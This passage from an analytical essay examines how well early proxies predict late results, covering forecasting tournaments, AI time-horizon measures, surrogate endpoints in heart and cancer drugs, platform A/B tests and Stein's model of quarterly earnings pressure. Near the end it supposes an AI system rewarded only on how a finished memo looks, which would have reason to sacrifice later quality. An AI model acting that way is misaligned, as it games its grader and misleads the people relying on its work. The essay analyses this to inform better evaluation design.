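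*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the other participants, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much. If the participants with better records on short questions had leaned toward one side, outsiders would have had some reason to trust that side without waiting until 2100.

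By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared each person's accuracy on those questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

If the most accurate quarter of forecasters on short questions put some risk at 1% and the least accurate quarter put it at 10%, it would be reasonable to lean toward 1%. If both quarters give about the same estimate, their records offer no reason to lean either way, even if accurate short-run forecasters are also the best judges of 2100. Nobody can check whether they are until the century is over. Similar estimates therefore don't show that accuracy on short questions is useless for long ones, or that both sides of a disagreement about the risk are equally right.

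The 38 questions were also a weak test of the judgment needed to forecast to 2100. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Those rules do well on most short questions because most things don't change much in three years. Applying either rule to human extinction gives a forecast that it won't happen, because it never has. Someone who reasons this way can therefore score well on short questions without having any insight into unprecedented events.

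The outcomes seem to favor one group over the other only on the AI questions. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, while specialists had given 24.6%. For the gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. One might conclude that the specialists' greater pessimism about AI deserves more weight.

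That adjustment is reasonable but should be small. The four results all came from the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Predicting how fast AI improves is also different from predicting whether it will do great harm. And the specialists did worse than the superforecasters on some climate questions. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. More results are due in 2030 and will show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

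### How long a task AI can finish

Measures of AI's ability to do long tasks are easy to mistake for evidence about distant outcomes. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for software developers, showed this figure rising from 1 hour to 12 across four Claude models. An AI with a 12-hour time horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less time than a person would.

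METR measures the length of the work, while the horizon in the flood example is the wait after the work is done. The adviser's two-month memo is about 350 hours of work. Going from 1 hour to 12 takes between three and four doublings, and going from 12 to 350 would take about five more, so an AI system may be able to produce such a memo before long. But to calculate a success rate, evaluators have to know whether each attempt succeeded, so they need tasks that someone can grade at the end. A long time horizon on those tasks shows that a system can stay on track through a long job, but it is no evidence that the system would choose rightly between building a barrier and moving houses.

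The figures may have risen because skill on shorter tasks carries over to longer ones, because developers trained the newer models on longer tasks, or both. The totals can't separate the two explanations.

In a simulated business, a model has to wait to see the results of its decisions. In early 2025 the startup Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. Newer models have done better, and a later version of the test lasts a simulated year.

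The final bank balance comes at the end of a simulated year, but the developer doesn't have to wait a year to see it. The business also sells something nearly every day, so the effect of a bad price shows up within a simulated week. The firm that loses money on charging stations for five years gets no such signal. A developer could simulate that firm too, but would first have to decide how quickly drivers in the simulation switch to electric cars, which is what the firm needs its adviser to judge.

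## Whether early measures agree with late results

People in medicine, development economics and online platforms have graded work by early measures and later checked those measures against the results. A plausible proxy once led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed people. On online platforms, a measure taken after two weeks usually leads to the same decision as one taken after two months.

### Heart drugs that passed the early test

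After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, which start before the heart's lower chambers have filled. Doctors in the 1970s and 1980s knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. They also had a good explanation, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and extra beats can turn into a chaotic, deadly rhythm. So doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but according to Japan's *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, nobody had verified that this prevented sudden death.

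In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. They first gave patients the drugs and kept those whose extra beats were suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already passed the early test. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as Journal Watch (1991) reported. The organizers stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths. They went on testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that early too, although it suppressed the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

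A surrogate index, which predicts a late outcome from early measures, would have been wrong about whether the drugs raised or lowered deaths. Suppose old records showed that 6% of untreated patients with frequent extra beats died within a year, and 3% of those with few. The index would predict that suppressing the beats saves three lives per 100 patients. Even if the records were accurate, the prediction would be wrong, because the drugs also affected the heart in another way. Patients on the drugs had no more nonfatal heart attacks or rhythm problems than patients on placebo, but they were more likely to die of such events, and the researchers couldn't say exactly why. The index assumes that a treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures, but Chen notes that treatments commonly affect it in other ways too.

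Doctors learned from CAST not to trust an untested proxy, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they then applied its late result too broadly. They avoided the drugs in people with many other heart conditions that CAST had never studied, on the untested assumption that these patients were comparable to those in the trial.

### Cancer drugs that shrink tumors

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumor that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must later run a trial to confirm the benefit. Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs.

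Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined 90 early approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for one use of a cancer drug. They estimated that 178,708 patients on Medicare, the US government health insurance for people aged 65 and over, received these drugs before the drugs gained full FDA approval or lost their approval. Of these patients, 45.3% got a drug that has lengthened life in trials, 48.2% got one that hasn't, and 6.5% got one whose effect on survival is unknown.

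An earlier count found a lower success rate. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) examined 392 American approvals of cancer drugs between 2006 and early 2023. For 147 of the approvals based on a surrogate endpoint, researchers later tested whether patients lived longer, and 38 (26%) passed. This count is generous because it includes any drug that showed a survival benefit in at least one later randomized trial, even if other trials showed none. Some of the other 109 may still lengthen lives, since a trial can be too small to show a real gain, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their tumors grow, which can hide a benefit.

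These figures make surrogate endpoints look poor, but they don't show that the FDA should have waited for survival data. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access gave patients 76,164 extra years of life, an average of about five months each. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68.4% of that gain, and the other 87 produced the remaining 24,000 years or so. Waiting would have delayed all 90 approvals, including those three. A regulator who can't tell beforehand which drugs will help most may reasonably approve them all and reassess them later.

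Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, however, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, which is above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American health economists commonly treat as good value. In breast cancer, 31,245 patients gained a total of 1,648 years of life, about 19 days each, at a cost of $7.4 billion. These estimates come from a model that assumed no gain from drugs without survival data, which may understate the benefit. But when insurance records didn't show which of several similar uses a drug was given for, the model assumed the one with the largest gain, which may overstate the benefit.

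Breast cancer drugs that didn't lengthen life stayed in early access for an average of 36 months, compared with 16 months for those that did, so more patients took the ones that didn't work. If early access had been limited to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life would have fallen to about $179,000.

The FDA also often checked one proxy against another. It gave full approval to 51 of the 90 uses, but only 25 of those had shown a survival benefit. For the rest, it relied on surrogate endpoints again. A drug might win early approval because it shrinks tumors, then full approval because it delays their regrowth, without anyone learning whether patients live longer. Nor does anyone know how many useful drugs the early test rejected, because companies usually abandon a drug that doesn't affect tumors.

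### Nine programs and up to twenty years

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the surrogate index on nine long randomized trials of programs in poor countries, such as deworming pills, cash grants and psychotherapy. The final results came 5 to 20 years after the programs, with the longest wait for deworming in Kenya. For each trial, they hid the late results, predicted them from earlier surveys, and compared the predicted effect with the measured one.

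The true effect averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated it by about 0.05 on average. If yearly incomes in a region have a standard deviation of $1,000, a program that raised income by $105 would appear to raise it by about $55. Bernard and colleagues tried ten versions of the method, six of them based on machine learning, and all ten underestimated the effect on average.

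They had learned the link between early and late results from each trial's own control group, so the old records came from the same place and time as the new ones. A funder who has to use records from another country would probably do worse. Their main explanation is that the surveys missed some of the ways the programs helped. For example, deworming might raise adult income partly by improving children's social skills.

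Bernard and colleagues also blamed cautious predictions, which put most people close to the average. Any good prediction from weak evidence does this, but the caution shrinks the estimated effect of a program only if the early measures miss or blur part of what the program did, as the noisy measures in Lal and colleagues' model do.

Nothing in the early data reliably showed which estimates would be wrong. The index was about equally biased in trials where it predicted people's late results very well and in trials where it hardly predicted them at all. An index can predict income well by picking up differences between rich and poor families that the program doesn't change. The error seemed to grow by about 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year between the last early survey and the final result, and to be larger for complicated programs than for simple ones, but both patterns could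 be due to chance.

The index was more precise than the real late results, with standard errors 52% as large on average. Whether this makes up for the bias depends on the size of the trial. The bias also varied from one outcome to another, and a typical systematic error, counting both the average shortfall and this variation, was 0.102 standard deviations. In a simple trial with 1,000 people split evenly into two groups, chance alone gives a standard error of 0.063. The typical errors are then:

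- waiting for the result: 0.063
- using the index: √(0.102² + (0.52 × 0.063)²) = 0.107

By this calculation, the index is more accurate than waiting for the late results only in trials with fewer than about 280 people. In larger trials, the index gives the economists a faster but less accurate answer.

A funder choosing between programs may not mind if the index shrinks every effect, as long as it ranks them correctly. In eight of the nine trials, larger true effects tended to go with larger predicted ones. But on average, a true effect 0.3 standard deviations larger came with a predicted effect only 0.09 larger, so small errors could easily change the ranking.

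A funder also cannot simply add 0.05 to every estimate. Researchers usually pay for a long follow-up when a program's early results look promising, so these nine trials may not represent programs in general. The index may also overestimate effects. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how this happens when people in the old records received further help later. If children who did well at eight were more likely to win scholarships at fourteen, the index would include the scholarships' effects in the estimated benefit of higher early scores. It would then overestimate the effect of a new program that raises scores but offers no scholarships.

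Results from American job training programs are mixed. In California's GAIN program, the index came close to the true nine-year gain using six quarters of data. But *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reports a similar test on Job Corps, a federal training program for young people, in which the standard index again fell well short of the real effect.

### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

Online platforms have far more cases to learn from. They test a change by showing it to some randomly chosen users and comparing them with users who don't see it. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of experts from 15 platforms, who agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short run and the long run. The experts cited Microsoft researchers who couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant gain had become a significant loss, or the reverse.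 The experts also thought that published accounts exaggerate how often reversals happen, because reversals are more interesting to write about.

The experts were describing the tests that companies chose to continue. Teams usually stop a test with a very large effect, whether good or bad, so nobody sees how that effect would have developed. The experts acknowledged that little systematic public evidence exists on how effects change over time.

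The largest published check comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 versions of the service's recommendation system from 200 tests. They used each user's first 14 days to predict the average over 63 days. The prediction led to the same conclusion as the full 63 days in about 95% of cases.

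That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the versions showed no significant effect after 63 days, and always predicting "no effect" would have been right just as often. Choosing which versions to launch is a harder test. Of the versions predicted to win, 79% did win at 63 days, and these made up 65% of all the winners. None of the versions predicted to win were harmful in the full data.

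Shorter tests miss a third of the winners, but a company can make up for this by running more of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many winners as before, and that cutting tests from 63 days to 14 would make room for up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the company has enough good ideas to test. A company with three ideas a year would do better to run the longer tests.

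The experts also said a simple early version of the target is hard to beat. To predict time spent on a site over six months, for example, a company might look at time spent in the first week. They preferred simple measures partly because managers want to know why a number changed, and an index built from dozens of inputs is hard to explain. But they mostly judged a measure by whether it led to the right decision, which is easier than estimating the size of the effect accurately.

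### Clickbait and advertisements

The clearest reversals came from changes to the quality of what people see. Facebook's ranking system pushes down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. The company removed these and other quality filters for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and a similar one at YouTube. When YouTube showed people fewer videos that it classed as "trashy", they watched 0.5% less than the comparison group after three weeks but more after three months.

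A click shows that a headline worked once, but it takes time and many disappointing clicks for people to learn not to come back. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often. A company that judged Bing by the number of searches might at first have mistaken the damage for an improvement.

At the music service Pandora, the early result was in the right direction but much too small. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, varied the number of advertisements for nearly 35 million listeners over 21 months. People listened less when they heard more advertisements, and the effect kept growing for more than a year. An increase of 1% in advertisements cut listening by about 0.02% in the first month and about 0.07% by the end.

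A one-month test at Pandora would have predicted that one more advertisement per hour, an increase of about 28%, would reduce listening by roughly 0.6%, but the real loss was about 2%. If Pandora were willing to lose up to 1% of listening for the extra revenue, the short test would have led it to the wrong decision, even though it showed the right direction. In a later Pandora experiment that varied advertising for more than seven million people, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) reported that the effect on listening again took over a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months.

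### Why some proxies hold up

Early measures seem to work best when they measure the same thing as the late result, only sooner. Netflix wanted a 63-day average, and the first 14 days made up more than a fifth of that period. Tumor shrinkage and fewer extra heartbeats are not part of living longer, so someone has to show that they lead to it, and the new treatment can break that connection. But measuring the same thing early isn't enough if people are still adjusting. Facebook measured activity at one month and at two years, and the results differed because users had not yet tired of the clickbait at one month.

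Many past cases also help show how good a proxy is. Netflix compared a new early measure with its old one on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests it planned to run. It adopted the new measure and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). But having many past cases doesn't make a proxy reliable. Cancer researchers have many, and they show only a weak to moderate link between the usual surrogate endpoints and survival.

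The past cases should be experiments if possible. When Goli, Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of advertising from ordinary records of who had heard how many advertisements, some methods suggested that more advertisements would reduce paid subscriptions. The experiment showed that more advertisements increased them, because people subscribed to escape the advertisements. The cases also need to resemble the new one. The platform experts warned that an index learned from tests of notifications could badly mislead a team that is changing how posts are ranked.

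All these checks cover short waits compared with those in much strategy and policy work:

| Check | Wait for the late result |
|---|---|
| Netflix tests | 63 days |
| CAST | 10 months on average |
| Pandora advertising | 21 months |
| Facebook filters | 2 years |
| Cancer drugs | at least 4 years |
| Nine development trials | 5 to 20 years |

A platform may treat two months as the long run, but the flood council would have to wait 69 years for a 50% chance of seeing its barrier tested. That is more than three times the longest wait in the table. Nobody has checked early measures over such a long period, and the nine trials offer only weak evidence about how quickly the errors grow.

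Proxies also predict late results better when nobody is trying to game them. One platform expert described a team that had learned from past tests that users active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60. The team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 without making anyone like the service more. Clickbait writers game Facebook's ranking in a similar way, by writing for the clicks it rewards. The philosopher Bennett Holman has argued that sponsorship bias, meaning research that favors whoever pays for it, was massive in the case of the heart drugs. The makers had a financial interest in doctors believing that fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths.

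Bernard and colleagues built their index years after the programs in the nine development trials ended, so nobody in the trials had anything to gain from a high score. Even without that incentive, the index captured only about half of the true effect. A council that paid its adviser based on the barrier's first-year cost would also give the adviser a reason to put off expensive work until the second year.

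## What quarterly judgement does to firms

Critics have long accused company managers of putting off expensive work to make the current quarter look better, much as an adviser might delay it until the second year to make the first look cheap. American companies with publicly traded shares report their profits each quarter. Investors compare the figure with analysts' forecasts, and the share price can move within minutes. A new drug or a well-trained sales force may take years to pay off, but its cost comes out of the current quarter's profit. Economists have studied this conflict for decades, so managers are the best-documented case of people doing long-term work while being judged on short-term numbers.

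*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers who care about the share price can be short-sighted even when investors understand exactly what they are doing. Investors who know that managers push up current profits can allow for it, which would seem to leave managers with nothing to gain. Stein's result contradicted the economist Michael Jensen's 1986 argument that managers would be short-sighted only if they cared too little about the share price or misunderstood it.

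### Nobody is fooled and nobody can stop

Stein starts with a company's natural earnings, the profit it would make if its manager did nothing to change when profits appear. Part of any rise in natural earnings will last and part is temporary luck, but nobody can tell them apart. So when earnings rise, investors treat some of the rise as lasting and raise their earnings estimates for every later year.

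The manager can also raise this year's earnings by b at the expense of next year's, for example by charging customers too much or by cutting the staff who look after them. Investors can't tell this apart from a good year. It costs c(b) in the following year, so

reported earnings = natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

Each extra dollar costs more than the last, because the manager gives up the least valuable projects first. If investors require a 10% return, the first dollar costs $1.10 next year and later dollars cost more. The owners would therefore be best off if b were zero.

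The manager sells a fraction π of their shares at today's price and keeps the rest. Let r be the return that investors require and α the share of a surprise in earnings that they treat as lasting. The manager keeps raising b until the last dollar costs, next year,

c′(b) = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πα ÷ r)

Suppose r is 10%, the manager sells a fifth of their shares, and investors treat a tenth of any surprise as lasting. The formula gives 1.1 ÷ 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.65, so the manager gives up as much as $1.65 next year to report one more dollar now. The extra dollar raises this year's dividend by $1. Investors also expect another 10 cents every year, which is worth $1 today, so the company's market value rises by $1. The manager collects that gain on the fifth of the shares they sell, and bears next year's cost only on the four-fifths they keep.

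Suppose a company's natural earnings are $100 million a year, and bringing forward b million dollars of earnings costs it 1.1b + 0.0275b² million dollars the next year. When b is 10, the last dollar brought forward costs $1.65. Each year the manager brings forward $10 million and pays $13.75 million for having done so the year before, so the company reports earnings of $96.25 million. Investors expect this, add back $3.75 million, and correctly conclude that natural earnings are $100 million.

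| In millions of dollars | Reported earnings | Investors' estimate of natural earnings | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager never lifts earnings, and investors know it | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The manager always lifts earnings, and investors know it | 96.25 | 100 | 962.5 |
| The manager stops for a year, and investors don't know it | 86.25 | 90 | 952.5 |

Investors make no mistake in the second row, yet the company is worth $37.5 million less than in the first. The manager doesn't stop because, as the third row shows, investors would see earnings $10 million below what they expected and conclude that the business had had a bad year.

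A manager who owns 1% of the company would lose $100,000 in dividends by stopping, and another $20,000 on the shares they sell. Next year's higher earnings would be worth only $100,000 to them today, so they would be $20,000 worse off. An owner who kept every share would gain, because they would give up $10 million now for $13.75 million next year, which is worth $12.5 million today. If investors trusted the manager not to lift earnings, the manager would gain the same $20,000 by lifting them anyway, so the trust couldn't last. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best given what the other will do, and both end up worse off.

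This adds to the case against checkable criteria. Christiano worried about judges who couldn't see that the work had gone wrong. Here the work suffers even though the judges recognize all the padding, because they expect it and mark down anyone who leaves it out.

The pressure depends on how much investors can infer about a firm's future from its current earnings. It is weak in a young biotechnology company whose profits depend on a drug that doesn't exist yet, and stronger in a mature business. Stein reports a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." The pressure also falls on spending that investors can't recognise as investment. They can see the cost of a new factory in the accounts, but the cost of extra attention to customers looks like an ordinary expense.

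Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that began investing in small technology companies in 1980. Their losses didn't reduce Analog's reported profits until accounting standards changed in 1985. Over the next three years, the losses averaged 18% of profits. Analog's new investment in such companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. One company is weak evidence, but the way the investments were reported had changed, with no obvious change in their economics.

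### What managers admit and what they do

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 senior financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. Of these, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project to do so, even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value. To keep earnings smooth, 78% would give up some of the company's value.

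Some executives explained that investors assume any healthy company can find an extra cent or two per share, so one that misses by that much must be hiding something worse. This explanation nearly matches the third row of the table. But the executives were describing what they think they would do, and "a small sacrifice" could mean very little money.

*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) finds that companies' profits bunch just above analysts' forecasts. If managers never adjusted profits to meet the forecasts, about as many companies should land just above as just below. Companies that just met their forecasts had slower growth in research spending and produced less innovation afterward, and managers who just missed were paid less. Equitable Growth's *The potential costs of "short-termism" to U.S. economic growth*, which describes an early version of the study, puts the difference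 in research growth at 2.5%.

Terry then built a model of the whole economy to estimate the effects of this pressure. In the model, it lowers annual growth by 0.05 percentage points and social welfare by about 1%. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2% a year would be about 2.4% smaller after fifty years.

The same model implies that pressure to meet targets raises the value of the average company by about 1%, because it restrains managers who would otherwise spend money for their own purposes. The loss falls on other companies and customers, who share in the benefits of research. VoxEU's earlier *The macro impact of short-termism* estimated that the pressure lowered company value by about 1% and slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. The change of sign shows how much the estimate for shareholders depends on assumptions about what managers would do without the pressure. The finding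 that research spending grows more slowly is firmer.

Companies that just met a forecast may differ from those that just missed in ways that researchers can't see. Executives' pay offers a cleaner test. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen used the dates on which chief executives' shares vest to identify quarters when those executives had more reason to care about the current share price. These dates depend on grants made years earlier, so they are unlikely to reflect the current quarter's investment opportunities. In quarters when more shares vested, growth in research and capital spending fell, and companies gave investors more optimistic guidance about earnings.

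In terms of Stein's model, vesting raises π, and investment falls as he predicted. The fall could also reflect cuts to waste, since an executive about to sell shares has more reason to make them. But Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang (2022) later found that chief executives with more shares vesting were also more likely to have the company buy back its own shares or announce a takeover, and that returns over the following years were worse than after similar deals by executives with fewer shares vesting. That doesn't look like cutting waste, and it suggests that investors don't always see through these moves, whereas in Stein's model they do.

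The most direct test should be to compare public companies with private ones, which have no share price to worry about, but the results conflict. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) matched American companies by size and industry and found that private ones invested roughly 7% of their assets a year and public ones roughly 4%. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect if α matters. But Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021), using a representative sample of tax returns, found that public companies invested more, especially in research, and shifted their spending toward research after listing. Going public also raises money for risky projects that banks won't lend against, so the comparison reflects both the benefits and the pressures of the stock market.

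### Reporting more often, and less

If quarterly judgement harms investment, changing how often companies report should change how they invest. The United States has changed its reporting schedule several times. According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the agency required quarterly sales figures from some companies in 1946, dropped the requirement in 1953, introduced half-yearly reports in 1955 and moved to full quarterly reports in 1970.

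Studies of that period disagree about whether more frequent reporting was worth it. Arthur Kraft and colleagues (2018) followed companies as they moved from annual to half-yearly to quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, and found that investment fell substantially. Renhui Fu and colleagues (2020) found that innovation fell too. But an earlier study by Fu and colleagues (2012) found that more frequent reports also made it cheaper for companies to raise money from shareholders. Cheaper funding should encourage investment, so if both findings are right, something else about frequent reporting reduced investment by more. Stein's mechanism could explain this, and so could shareholders stopping bad projects.

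Britain required quarterly statements from 2007 until 2014, and the European Union withdrew its own rule around the same time. A study of EU companies by Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that those required to report quarterly did more to raise current earnings through real business decisions, such as overproducing or cutting discretionary spending. Studies of Britain and Singapore found little effect on investment, and the SEC judged the evidence on real decisions to be mixed.

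The British result is weaker evidence than it looks. The statements had to give only a general description of the company's position and of important events, and many contained no sales or profit figures for managers to inflate. Dropping the rule was not a clean experiment either, because most companies kept reporting quarterly. Cato Institute (2026) reports that about 91% were still doing so through 2015, and that about 40% of the hundred largest had gone half-yearly by 2017. In Austria, too, few companies stopped quarterly reporting altogether, though most left out the notes to their accounts.

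### Why the predicted harm is hard to find

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, thinks critics have blamed the stock market for too much. In *Stock Market Short-Termism*, he sets out their case that executives focus too much on quarterly earnings and cut research to please Wall Street, then checks it against the whole economy. American companies' research spending has risen relative to the economy, whereas it should have fallen if the critics were right. Investment in plant and equipment has weakened, but it has also weakened in rich countries that rely less on stock markets. Several of the companies that investors value most spend enormous sums on research.

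Steven Kaplan makes a related argument in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018). Critics have warned about short-termism since about 1980. If they were right, profits should have collapsed by now, but they have been near record highs. Venture capital funds should also have earned exceptional returns from the good projects that public companies neglected, but on the whole they haven't.

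One of the critics' favorite comparisons, between American and Japanese companies, gives no support to the idea that ignoring the share price makes an economy prosper. Stein cites a 1980s survey of about 500 large companies in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives, while Japanese executives ranked it last. Its interpreters thought this gave Japanese companies a competitive advantage. Japan's economy then stagnated through the 1990s while America's grew quickly, though many other things differed between the two countries.

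The best explanation for why markets can reward patience is that a share's price is a forecast of all the company's later profits. Suppose a company announces a modernization that will pay off in ten years. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that a trader who holds the share for a month can still profit, because the price rises as soon as other traders expect the payoff.

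This explains why loss-making start-ups can be worth billions. It also explains why share prices tend to rise when companies announce more capital spending, which Jensen took as evidence that managers don't underinvest. But Stein's model also predicts both facts. For a start-up, α is close to zero. And in the example above, the manager would turn down a hidden project that returned 50%, because it would have to return at least 65% to make up for the drop in this year's earnings. Investors should be pleased to learn that a project has passed such a strict test, so a rise in the price doesn't show whether managers are turning good projects away.

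Cohen Milstein's *SEC to Propose Rule Easing Financial Reporting Frequency from Quarterly to Semiannual* (2025) relays a columnist's argument that American companies are investing heavily in AI despite quarterly reports. This is good evidence that quarterly reports don't prevent large long-term investments. But investors can easily see spending on data centers, and Stein expected managers to cut spending that investors can't easily see.

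Roe and Kaplan have more trouble explaining the vesting evidence. If markets price distant profits correctly and managers respond to those prices, investment shouldn't follow a pay calendar the company set years before. They can answer that such effects are small, and national statistics couldn't prove them wrong. Those statistics can rule out a catastrophe, but they can't distinguish a small, steady loss from none. If economic growth varies by 2 percentage points from year to year, detecting Terry's 0.05 points with the formula used for fund managers would take (2 × 2 ÷ 0.05)², or 6,400 years.

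Quarterly pressure seems to change some decisions at certain times, mainly about spending that is easy to cut and hard to see. The claim that it has crippled American companies has little support. A loss of the size Terry estimates would be consistent with both the evidence on these decisions and companies' healthy profits, because in his model shareholders gain from the pressure while the public loses research.

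### A proposal to report twice a year

The United States may soon provide another test. In September 2025, President Trump called for an end to mandatory quarterly reporting (Ho, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*). On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. Companies would still file an annual report and could choose to keep the quarterly schedule. The SEC's chairman presented the proposal as part of a plan to encourage companies to go public and stay public (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*).

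By the July deadline, the proposal had drawn more than 63,000 individual letters and over 66,000 further signatures on form letters, according to Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The overwhelming majority opposed it. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, argued in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) that fewer reports would make it harder to spot trends in a company's performance. CCMR (2026), a research group on financial regulation, doubted that fewer reports would cure short-termism, which it thinks has several interacting causes.

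Supporters of the optional rule include FCLTGlobal (2026), an organization that promotes long-term investing, which says that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions. A group of accounting researchers backed the rule for a different reason in *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). They argued that the best schedule varies between companies, and that the quarterly report, Form 10-Q, often repeats what investors already know. About 80% of the quarterly filings in one study followed an earnings announcement, and share prices barely reacted to them.

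That last point weakens the case that the proposal would cure short-termism. The SEC found that larger companies issue an earnings release alongside about 92% of their quarterly and annual reports, compared with 56% for smaller ones. If a company stops filing the form but keeps announcing its quarterly profit, analysts will keep forecasting that profit and the manager will still have a target to meet. The proposal would reduce that company's paperwork without changing how investors judge it.

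Even a company that published no results between half-yearly reports would gain little time. Spending on a February advertising campaign that brings in sales in May would lower first-quarter profit but not half-year profit. Spending on a drug that takes ten years to develop would lower profit in both kinds of report. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) describes a group of professors who think the SEC has overstated the benefits of semiannual reporting and understated the harms. As of late November 2026, SEC staff were still meeting with commenters, according to the SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (2026), and the quarterly requirement remained in force.

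### Graded work without a share price

Unlike most people doing long-term work, managers can be judged today through a share price that reflects expected results decades away. The people who set that price lose money when they are wrong. The flood council has no such measure, because nobody can buy a stake in the adviser's memo and sell it at a profit when engineers find a mistake in a rival's plan.

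Thousands of companies also report every year, giving investors a long record they can use to work out roughly how much a typical manager lifts earnings and correct for it. A council that hires an adviser once in a generation can only guess how much the adviser's memo overstates the barrier's merits. Unlike the investors in Stein's model, it may be misled as well as badly served.

The manager in the example stopped at $10 million because they also kept four-fifths of their shares. As the share sold approaches 100%, the 1 − π in the formula approaches zero, and nothing in the model stops the manager from sacrificing next year's results. An adviser who collects the whole fee at handover and never works for the city again is in the same position, as is an AI system whose reward depends only on how the finished memo looks. Professional pride or reputation may restrain the adviser, but the fee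 gives them no reason to hold back. This is the strongest argument for making some of the reward depend on later results, despite the costs of deferred pay and the gaps in clawbacks.

The distinction between spending that a grader can see and spending that it can't carries over best from firms to the council. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between growth and profit margins as a version of Holmström and Milgrom's problem, in which workers neglect whatever the employer doesn't measure. Accountants reduce the problem by listing research separately from other costs, so that investors can see when a company has raised its profit by cutting research. The council could do the same by paying for the study of moving houses as a separate item. An adviser could then no longer skip the study and pass the saving off as efficiency. But the council would still need someone who could tell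 a good study from a bad one.

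## Whether judges can recognise good long-term work

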